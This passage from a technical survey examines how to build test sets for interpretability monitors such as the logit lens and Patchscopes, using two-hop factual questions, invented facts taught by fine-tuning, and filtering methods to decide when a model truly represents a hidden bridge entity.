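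| Variable | Does the input determine it? | Does the task require it? | Does the model represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, in "Is 38 + 57 even?" | Yes | No | Unknown without a test |
| 14, in "six months after August" | Yes | No | Yes, in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Tense, when all training sentences are in the past | Yes | No | Yes, in the networks tested |
| Line length, when continuing text of a fixed width | Yes | Yes, at least roughly | Yes, but the Jacobian lens does not show it |

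### Why a range of questions is better than one

A single question doesn't force a model to compute much, because the model could have stored the answer. Storing answers becomes harder as the range of questions grows. Suppose we have 40 animals, ten descriptions of each, and 25 properties to ask about. Storing every answer separately takes 10,000 entries. A model that identifies the animal first needs only 400 links from descriptions to animals and 1,000 facts about the animals. It can also answer combinations of descriptions and properties that it has never seen, so researchers can test it on them.

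A line of mathematical work examines what success across many tasks implies about an agent. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this work to Conant and Ashby's good-regulator theorem of 1970, which states that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a modern version, in which an agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

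These theorems support the general idea behind the tasks, but they don't validate any particular reading. The world model in the 2025 proof is information that one can extract from the agent's policy, or how it chooses actions. It need not appear as a separate "spider" pattern in some activation. A test set of a few hundred similar questions is also far less diverse than the goals that the proof assumes.

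### What the argument leaves open

If all three premises hold, we know that the model computed the concept "spider" or something that serves the same purpose. We don't know in which layer or at which token position it did so, or what format the result takes.

The argument does establish the order of the steps. Information moves only forward through the layers, so a model must look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, as Balesni and colleagues point out. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in one forward pass. The Jacobian lens ranked 21 highest at first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. We could not have worked out those depths from the sum alone.

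Searching everywhere for the hidden variable creates a problem of its own. If a monitor wrongly reported "spider" for 1% of the 340 activations that Gemma 3 4B computes on a ten-token prompt, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false report would be

$$1 - 0.99^{340} \approx 0.97$$

Real errors are not independent, but the example shows that finding "spider" somewhere in the model means little until we know how often the same search would find "ant".

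The format can also be unexpected. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the Llama work, the model represents a number as positions on several circles, each tracking the remainder after division by a different number. On the circles for 2, 5 and 10, the number 95 would be at positions 1, 0 and 5. A probe trained on these circles could recover the number, while a lens that checks for the token "95" might not. A miss therefore means only that this monitor did not find the variable where the researchers looked.

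### Why absence needs its own test

To measure false alarms, researchers need cases where they know the model does not represent a concept. The argument doesn't provide such cases, because a model may represent a variable it doesn't need, as the month and tense examples show.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to compute the hidden variable. Llama 3.1 8B often got month questions wrong when the interval was longer than a year, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of the tests on questions it had answered wrongly, moving the activation into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

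Researchers also can't create a negative example by telling the model not to think of a concept. When they asked Claude models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the Jacobian lens less often than when they asked the models to think about it, but more often than with no instruction, where the rate was close to zero. A good negative example therefore shouldn't mention the concept. Even then, if the concept doesn't appear in the lens, that doesn't prove it is absent from the model, because the lens is the instrument being tested.

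Shortcut questions provide a more useful contrast. A model can complete "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" by associating the tower with Paris, without identifying France. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by whether the model could still answer with parts of the prompt masked. Using the logit lens, they found information about the bridge entity (the unstated middle item, such as France) in the questions that seemed to need reasoning but not in the shortcut questions. A shortcut question is still only a probable negative, because the Dallas example shows that a model can use both routes at once.

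The safest negative is a fact the model cannot know. In one of the invented stories that Balesni and colleagues taught their models, Russ is married to Hay. A copy of the model that never learned this can name Russ's wife only by luck. If a monitor regularly reports "Hay" from that copy, it must be getting the name from something other than the model's knowledge of the marriage.

### A checklist for a task

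The objections give us four conditions to check before using a question to score a monitor.

1. The hidden variable appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The prompt also shouldn't give it away indirectly, as the name "University of Washington" does when the hidden variable is the country, an example from Yang, Kassner and colleagues. And the model has to answer straight away, without writing the middle step first.
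2. The model knows both component facts. Researchers can ask for the animal that spins webs and for the number of legs on a spider as separate questions. The model must also get the combined question right, because knowing the parts isn't enough. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of the combined questions for which it had answered every part correctly.
3. Researchers have excluded the shortcuts they can identify. Accuracy should fall to chance when they remove a necessary part of the question, and the answer shouldn't follow from a stored pair or a simpler calculation. "Is 38 + 57 even?" fails here if the hidden variable is meant to be 95.
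4. There are alternatives of the same kind that lead to different answers. An ant works as an alternative to a spider because it has six legs. A scorpion does not, because it has eight, and the model would answer "8" whichever of the two animals it had represented.

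## Two-hop questions about facts the model already knows

Public databases can supply many questions like the one about the spider. Wikidata, for example, stores facts as triplets such as (*Imagine*, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). When one triplet ends with the entity that begins another, a program can join them into a question and record the shared entity, here Lennon, as the bridge entity a monitor should find. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) generated 82,020 questions this way, including "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

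Lennon connects the two facts in the database, but a given model may not represent him when it works out the answer, Ono. Test designers therefore need to know which questions make a model represent the bridge entity, and where in the model to look for it.

### From Lennon to Ono

Biran and colleagues first removed questions with an obvious shortcut. They discarded the example above for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". They then read activations at two token positions, the end of the description ("the performer of Imagine") and the end of the prompt ("is"), and used Patchscopes to turn the activations into words.

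In six open models, the readings fit a process with three stages. In the early layers, the model retrieves the first fact when it reaches the end of the description, so the activation on "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon. Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity there in 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly.

In the middle layers, attention carries the result to the last position. To detect this, the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the description, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for traces of the bridge entity at the last position. At least one of these tests was positive for 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) identifies some of the attention heads that carry the result. Attention heads are units within a layer that move information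 between positions. In Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model, one group of these heads works across languages, and other groups each work for a single language.

In the later layers, the model looks up Lennon's spouse at the last position. When Llama 3 70B answered correctly, Patchscopes first recovered the bridge entity from the description at layer 27 on average, and the answer from the last position at layer 31. The gap was wider in the other five models, even though they have 32 to 40 layers and Llama 3 70B has 80. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar division in another model, with the transition between the two lookups at layer 5.

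Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at the last token in only 25% to 75% of questions. A monitor that reads only the last token could miss an entity that is easy to read a few words earlier, so test items should record where the description ends as well as which entity it describes.

### Resolved too late

Models often fail a two-hop question even though they can answer both halves separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that some of these failures happen because the model completes the first hop too late. Not every layer can look up every fact, so if a model identifies Lennon only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could supply his wife's name, and a forward pass doesn't return to them.

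The timing data only partly support this. The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first recovered the bridge entity at the end of the description.

| Model | Number of layers | When the model answered correctly | When it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
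| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

In three models, the bridge entity appeared at least one layer later in failures than in successes. In the other three the difference was small, and in two of those the entity appeared earlier in failures.

An experiment called back-patching provides more direct evidence. The researchers ran a model on a question it had failed, copied an activation from a later layer, and inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position in a second run, so that the layers in between could process it again. At least one such copy led to the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. But a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer to try, so some of the successes may be luck.

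Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) offer a partly different explanation in *Back Attention*. They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold. The model favoured the correct person in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity (here, Mozart's mother Maria) in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the bridge entity and favoured the person related directly to the subject (here, Mozart's own spouse).

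Word order helps explain the second kind of answer. The token "mother" comes before "spouse", so the model's activation on "mother" is the same as if the prompt had been "Mozart's mother is". Its late layers are already preparing to output "Maria". If the last position picks up this activation only in a late layer, the activation strengthens "Leopold" somewhat but "Maria" even more. On this account, the late layers can still look up the second fact, but the model outputs the bridge entity. In prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", by contrast, the model has already processed "spouse" when it reaches "the performer of Imagine".

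Questions that a model answers with the bridge entity are useless for scoring monitors, because the supposedly hidden variable is in the output and a lens that outputs "Maria" may only be showing the next word. Other failures are also unsuitable as negative examples, because Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity in at least 41% of failures in every model that Biran and colleagues tested.

### Early measurements of the two steps

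A few months before *Hopping Too Late*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tried to measure how often models take this route. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. Each has a matching one-hop prompt, here "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

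To test the first step, they defined an entity recall score:

$$\text{EntRec}_\ell(e) = \log\big[\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)\big]_{e}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at the end of the description, and the subscript $e$ selects the probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. If the model identifies the singer, the score for Stevie Wonder should be higher when the prompt mentions "Superstition" than when it mentions "Thriller". At the best layer, this was true for 71% of prompts in Llama 2 7B and 78% in Llama 2 70B, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers instead kept the song and changed the relation, for example from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of", the figures were 63% and 76%.

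For the second step, they nudged the activation in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest. If the model uses the bridge entity, its predictions for the two-hop prompt should then become more like its predictions for the one-hop prompt. This happened for 64% of prompts in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model, again compared with 50% by chance. Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it. Both tests succeeded for about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely by question type. In the 70B model, both tests succeeded more than 64% of the time for up to 12 of the 52 types.

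TwoHopFact gives a test designer a large answer key, but these results don't establish that the model takes the two-step route on any particular question. The tests looked for signs of that route even where another route might determine the output, and they didn't require the model to answer correctly. The entity recall score checks only the first token of a name, so it can't distinguish Stevie Wonder from Stevie Nicks. A designer can better use the results to choose among types of question, then check each question separately.

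### Countries and years

Yang, Kassner and colleagues then built a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude questions that models could answer from memory. Their Olympics question about Scarlett Johansson illustrates the problem. They removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training data, as well as those where a model could guess the answer or get it from part of a name.

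Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without written reasoning, counting only questions for which it knows both facts. For the best models, latent composability was about 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. The models did much better overall when they could write out the steps, so the difficulty lay in combining the facts within one forward pass.

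This difference affects both the number and the quality of usable test questions. Suppose we have 1,000 questions of each kind for which the model knows both facts. It would answer about 800 of the country questions correctly, but only about 50 of the year questions. If a blind guess has a 2% chance of being right, about 19 of the 50 correct year answers would be lucky guesses, compared with about 4 of the 800 correct country answers. If a monitor failed to find the year in those 19 cases, we would count that as an error even though the monitor might be right.

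A good score on a test made up only of country questions may not carry over to year questions, let alone to less familiar concepts. The researchers found representations of the intermediate answer more often in types of question with high composability, so the questions that are easiest to collect are also the ones where a monitor is most likely to find something. It would be better to report results separately for each type of bridge entity than to average over all the questions that pass the filters.

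### Two routes at once

Filtering out questions that have shortcuts can also remove questions whose label is correct. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues traced both the path through Texas and the shortcut to Austin. They did this in a replacement model, which approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then tested the result on Haiku itself by suppressing groups of features.

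Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left those for Texas largely unchanged, but the model stopped answering with capitals. We would expect this if the model identifies the state and finds its capital in separate steps. The answer key "Texas" is therefore correct for this prompt, although a strict filter might discard it because Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts.

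Building a test set by tracing each question this way would take a lot of work, and the tracing often fails. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes, so we can't tell from the Dallas result how often the two routes coexist.

Yang, Sun and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to separate questions answered by reasoning from those answered by a shortcut. For a question about the main language of the country where Machu Picchu is located, they take the 1,000 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest at the end of "Machu Picchu". They then calculate what share of these tokens occurs in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity, Peru, and what share occurs in passages about the answer, Spanish. They call each share an attribute rate (AR) and compare the two with the attribute rate ratio:

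$$\text{ARR} = \log\frac{\text{AR}(\text{bridge entity})}{\text{AR}(\text{answer})}$$

A positive ARR counts as reasoning, and zero or a negative ARR as a shortcut. In Llama 2 7B, the average rates for reasoning questions were 58% for the bridge entity and 38% for the answer, giving an ARR of 0.42. For shortcut questions they were 5% and 35%, giving an ARR of −1.95. When the researchers encouraged shortcuts by fine-tuning the model on texts that mentioned the first entity and the answer together, the rate for the bridge entity in reasoning questions fell from 58% to 27%, so the ratio changed as it should.

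The metric agreed with the researchers' labels about 90% of the time. The researchers based these labels mainly on the model's behaviour, such as whether it could still answer with parts of the question masked and whether it named the bridge entity when it wrote out its reasoning. Of the 5,530 questions in the dataset, they labelled 543 as reasoning and 2,246 as shortcuts for Llama 2 13B. The rest, about half, fitted neither definition.

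Because shortcuts were so much more common, even an accuracy of 90% would leave many shortcuts among the questions selected as reasoning. At the reported accuracies for this model, the metric would correctly select about 480 reasoning questions but also select about 197 shortcuts, so 29% of the selected questions would have the wrong label.

A more basic problem with using the ARR to choose test items for a lens is circularity. The ratio is high when the logit lens already shows words related to the bridge entity. If a model represents Peru in a form the lens can't read, designers who select questions by ARR will probably discard that question, and the lens will then look better than it is. They can avoid this by selecting questions based on the model's behaviour and using the ARR only as an additional check on monitors that work differently.

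### Newer models and longer chains

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do far more without writing anything down. Results from January 2026 cover a stricter set of questions, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The hidden variable is 86, and the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

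Several features of this set make its labels more trustworthy. Each template has many possible answers, so always giving the most likely one would be right less than 5% of the time. The set also leaves out descriptions such as "17th US president", which are so common that a model may treat them almost as another name for the person. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly, so almost all its failures on the combined questions came from combining facts. Many of the hidden variables are numbers, including years, which were the hardest bridge entities in SOCRATES. The two sets differ too much for an exact comparison, but poor performance on years evidently wasn't permanent.

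The scores for Gemini depend partly on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Filler contains no information about the answer and doesn't add layers, but it gives the model more token positions in which to compute. This makes more questions usable for testing monitors, but the hidden variable could be at any of several hundred extra positions, and searching all of them would produce more false alarms. There is a small chance that the Gemini scores are too high, because the model has no setting that turns off reasoning. The test counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong, but it couldn't rule out reasoning that the provider didn't return.

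GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, can follow even longer chains. In one set of prompts, the answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one a city's airport is named after, and each version of the prompt describes the city less directly.

| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
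| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 or 50 attempts at a single prompt, so small differences mean little. The design would still be useful for testing monitors. All four versions have the same answer, but Belgrade is a hidden variable only in the last three, and the Danube only in the last two. A researcher could check whether a monitor reports each entity when the prompt no longer names it.

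Broader tests also found a large improvement. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. They estimated this length at about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes and lists multi-hop lookup among the tasks where Astra did much better.

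A model's number of layers should limit how many facts it can chain. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Astra may partly escape the limit set by layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. A bridge entity identified late in one round could then enter the early layers in the next, much as in back-patching. It is unclear whether this explains the improvement, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater general ability.

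Outside researchers can't read the activations of Gemini or Astra, so they have to test monitors on open models. Very small ones are poorly suited to this test. In *Physics of Language Models*, models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing on two-hop questions about birth years, even with all the facts in the prompt. Larger open models should yield more usable questions, but a monitor may score differently on the strongest systems.

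Longer chains also make it harder to say where a monitor should find each step. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops that the models had answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the steps of two-hop questions appeared in the expected order. The bridge entity was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of the subject, and the answer was first readable at layer 10.1, at the last position. With four hops, the answer was readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

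Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later attention layers select among them. Stored associations could also produce this pattern. The researchers selected questions by whether the model answered the whole question and its parts correctly, which doesn't rule out shortcuts. Either way, a scoring rule that accepts a bridge entity only if it appears before the answer would suit two-hop questions but could reject correct readings on longer chains.

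## Two-hop questions about invented facts taught by fine-tuning

Researchers can rarely rule out that a model has stored the answer to a two-hop question about real facts, but they can if they invent the facts. Suppose they make up that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and they put these two facts in separate training documents. No text the model has read links Russ to Showing, so if it correctly names the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it can't be repeating an answer it has read.

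However, a model that has learned both facts often can't combine them, and when it can't, nobody knows whether it represents the bridge entity that a monitor is meant to find.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets like this one, each consisting of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 triplets, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning. These gave the model practice in combining facts. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop question for the test. They wrote every question and answer in 30 different ways, so that the model would learn the fact and not just a sentence. This came to

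$$30 \times (450 \times 4 + 243 \times 2) = 68{,}580$$

training examples. Every name is a single token for Llama 3, which would also make the triplets convenient for testing a lens.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written reasoning, they scored at chance. In that test, the open models could choose only among the valid answers, and a response that also named the spouse didn't count. Throughout training, the two open models' loss on the correct cities was about the same as on shuffled ones, so the right answer wasn't even slightly more likely. This failure is now known as the two-hop curse, after the paper's original title.

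The researchers tried two repairs. One addressed the order of the layers, since the model has to look up Russ's marriage before Hay's birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone should still leave accuracy at around 50%. They forced the right order by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

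The other repair added a term to the training loss to make the model represent the spouse at the last token of the description ("Russ's spouse"). The researchers computed this term from the layer 10 activation at that token. In one version, the term was low if the logit lens decoded "Hay" from the activation. In the other, it was low if the activation resembled the model's input embedding for "Hay", the list of numbers with which the model starts when it processes that token. The added loss reached zero on the training questions, but the models did not learn to represent the right spouse in new ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether representing the spouse would have been enough.

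### Easier conditions

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts about a triplet appeared in the same training document. It still scored above chance when facts about three other triplets separated them. With ten in between, it no longer did, though its loss was still better than chance. Questions based on facts from the same document are less useful for testing monitors because they lose the main advantage of invented facts. If Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn to associate them directly, as the researchers acknowledge.

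Models can also combine invented facts that they read in the prompt, but then the bridge entity is no longer hidden, because the prompt names it. *ImplicitHop* (2026) hid a chain of facts with invented names among 16 decoy chains, and recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. When the models had to recall real facts instead, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions.

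A compromise is to invent only one of the facts. In their semi-synthetic test, Balesni and colleagues made up people and linked them to real things. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. They built 17 datasets of about 20 such facts each, covering 63 types of question, and trained a separate model on each dataset.

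The models recalled more than 99% of the taught facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about real things. They correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. This is well above chance, and no earlier text can have contained the answers, because Nadia is invented. But it is far below 65%, so the models often failed to combine two facts they knew. Accuracy varied widely with the type of entity, as it does for natural facts.

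### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the trouble arises because the bridge entity has two roles. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it gets "Hay" as an input. To answer the two-hop question, it must use the result of the first lookup to start the second, but an activation suited to producing "Hay" may not be suited to looking up facts about Hay. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then receives it as an ordinary input.

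This would explain the failure with invented facts, but the model correctly answers at least some questions about Scala. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied similar cases in OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. In one case, they taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and asked what language people speak in his city. In the other, they taught it that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and asked for the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple. Tokyo is the bridge entity in both cases, but the new fact is the first hop in one and the second hop in the other.

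The researchers ranked 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave each one. Ranks started at 0, so a random ranking would put the correct answer at 9.5 on average. They also repeated the training with some layers frozen.

| Layers that could change in training | Rank of "Japanese" and similar answers (new fact first) | Rank of "John Doe" and similar answers (new fact last) |
|---|---|---|
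| All | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in every condition that allowed training, but its performance on the two-hop questions depended heavily on where it had stored them. Testing the facts separately therefore doesn't show that the model has stored them where it can use them to answer a two-hop question.

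The right layers were not enough for Russ and Hay, though. One difference is that OLMo had already learned about Tokyo. Feng and colleagues propose that models learn to use stored facts when they are trained on consequences of facts they have already learned. To test this, they linked each city to an animal, such as Tokyo to a tiger, and used invented words to teach the model facts, such as "John Doe dax Tokyo", and their consequences, such as "John Doe wug the tiger". They then taught it "dax" facts about new people. The model was much better at working out these people's animals if the earlier training had presented the facts before the consequences, or mixed the two, than if the consequences had come first.

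In the "dax" experiment, the new people lived in the same cities as the old ones, so the model had already practised going from Tokyo to the tiger. The 450 practice triplets also contained both facts and consequences, but Hay appears in only one triplet, and the model never practised going from Hay to Showing as part of a longer question.

Experiments with small models trained from scratch suggest that this matters a lot. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) excluded certain facts from the last step of all two-hop training questions. The models then failed every kind of test question that needed those facts in the last step, even when they had practised using the same facts in the first step. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions that ask, for example, for the birthday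 of someone's friend. The model very rarely answered correctly about people held out of the two-hop training, even when it could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes the problem to what different layers learn to do. When a model is asked only for Hay's birthplace, its lower layers can find Showing, and its upper layers only have to turn that into an output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers are used to find Hay, so the upper layers have to get from Hay to Showing, which they have never learned to do.

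To check this in an eight-layer model, the researchers tried to predict the final activation from the one at layer 5 with a single matrix. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers were still doing substantial computation. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, with activations as inputs, greatly improved the results. So did a looped design that runs the same four layers twice. Accuracy on questions whose last step had never appeared in a two-hop training question rose from near chance to 97%, or 84% if the first step hadn't appeared in one either.

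Looping doesn't always help. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models to predict every token, as language models do, instead of only the answer. A looped transformer trained this way answered almost no questions whose bridge entities were absent from its two-hop training. The rule from the small models is probably also too strict for large ones. OLMo ranked John Doe near the top as mayor, although it had never been trained to use that fact in a longer question. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads a fact over many layers, which may be why some of it is available in late enough layers.

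### Saying Japan and reading Japan

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides the most direct test of the idea that outputs make poor inputs. Shi taught models a new fact about a person they already knew, such as that she is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for her country's head of state. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters correctly answered about 30% of 213 such questions, compared with 51% to 54% for the same kinds of questions about the facts they had known before.

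Shi then recorded the activation on "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of the description of the woman's country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28% to about 54%. Inserting the activation for her old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the models could still look up the head of state, but fine-tuning had not given them a form of "Japan" that the lookup could use.

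Based on this result, Shi added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_\ell(\text{her country}) - h_\ell^{\text{original}}(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{original}}(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}$$

The term is zero when the description produces the same activation as the word "Japan" does in the original model. With this term, the three models answered 62% to 71% of the questions correctly. When Shi instead pulled the activation towards the direction that makes a model output "Japan", and kept everything else unchanged, the models answered only 22% to 23% correctly. This fits the explanation by Balesni and colleagues, and suggests that their logit-lens reward used the wrong target.

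The new term also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the semi-synthetic questions, from 17% with ordinary fine-tuning to 49%. Accuracy was 67% when the question named the real entity. But the method needs an entity that the model already represents usefully. The original model has no useful representation of Hay to copy, so these results don't show why fully invented chains fail.

### A correct answer that skips the bridge

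A model that has to recognise Hay as the same entity in both roles might benefit from practising this. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training examples whose input and correct output are the same bridge entity, such as answering "Hay" when given "Hay". Small models trained from scratch on single facts could answer two-hop questions only when these examples were included.

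Surprisingly, this even worked in a simplified model with one layer, which has no later layer in which to look up a second fact. In this model, every input token adds a fixed set of scores for all possible outputs. The score for Showing is therefore

$$W_{\text{Russ, Showing}} + W_{\text{spouse, Showing}} + W_{\text{birthplace, Showing}}$$

where each $W$ is one token's contribution. The added examples teach the model to give "Hay" a high score when it reads "Hay", and the birthplace fact teaches it to give "Showing" a high score too. The marriage teaches it to give "Hay" a high score when it reads "Russ". Training favours solutions that reuse the same patterns, so "Russ" also acquires some of Hay's preference for Showing. The word "birthplace" raises the scores of all cities, and Showing wins. The model gets the right answer through a direct link from Russ to Showing, without computing Hay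 as an intermediate step.

Invented facts rule out answers that the model has read, but they don't rule out direct links that form in the weights while it learns the separate facts, which is a problem for the answer key. Lin and colleagues found possible signs of such links in larger pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then used prompts that left out the relation between a novel and its author, such as "the novel was born in the city of". The author's birthplace became a more likely completion, especially where the model could also answer the full question.

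That result could also occur if a model that has just learned who wrote a novel represents the author whenever it reads the title, then looks up the birthplace in the normal way. The bridge entity, the author, would still be there for a monitor to find. Dropping the relation is a useful warning test, but it can't distinguish a direct link between title and birthplace from an unprompted lookup through the author.

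### What to do when the monitor reports nothing

When a model answers questions about Russ's spouse at chance level, we have no reason to assume that it represents Hay, but it might. In the small models that Ye and colleagues trained, the logit lens recovered bridge entities in 92.1% of cases for facts used in two-hop training, when the models had memorised their training questions but couldn't yet answer new ones. A monitor could therefore be right whether it reports "Hay" or nothing. Failed items have no reliable label, so a fair score leaves them out.

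When a taught fact replaces an older one, the label can be wrong. At the layer where the lookup ends, the activation for the person's country was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before Shi's fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this only to 38%, although the model could now state the new citizenship. A monitor that reported the old country would often be describing the activation correctly, but an answer key based on the taught fact would count it as an error. This problem doesn't arise with invented people, because they have no earlier citizenship.

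Semi-synthetic questions also need to be filtered to those the model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a 5% chance of guessing right whenever it fails to combine the facts. It then combines them on about 158 questions and guesses right on another 42. If the model represents the bridge entity on exactly those 158 questions, a perfect monitor would score only 16% on the full set and 79% on the 200 answered correctly. The model would have guessed the answers to the remaining 21%.

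To reduce lucky guesses, researchers can ask each question in several ways and keep it only if the model is right every time. This doesn't catch a model that always names the same popular answer. A better check is to train a second copy on reshuffled facts, as Feng and colleagues did for a different purpose. If Nadia's favourite language is Scala in the first copy's facts and Python in the second's, the second copy will be wrong if it still answers "Martin Odersky". As with natural facts, models also often name the bridge entity instead of the answer. In Shi's experiments, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or a related method named the new country instead of its head of state in between 25% and 56% of their errors.

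A monitor may fail to find the bridge entity even when the model answers correctly. Shi tested the logit lens on 1,302 real facts that Qwen2.5-7B had learned. The lens ranked the right entity among its top ten tokens for 78% of the facts when the model was about to state the fact, but for at most 0.1% when the entity served as a bridge, at any layer from 8 to 26. A lens that detects words the model is about to output can miss an entity that the model is preparing to use. When a monitor doesn't report the bridge entity, then, the monitor is more likely to be at fault on filtered items than on unfiltered ones.

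Filtering also leaves few questions. Shi's version of the semi-synthetic test has 1,380 questions, and Llama 3 8B answers about 235 of them correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. With the new loss term, it answers about 676 correctly. However, this training forces the activation at one layer to match the model's usual representation of the entity, so these questions would probably be easier than naturally occurring ones for a monitor that reads the same layer.

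## Hidden variables planted by researchers

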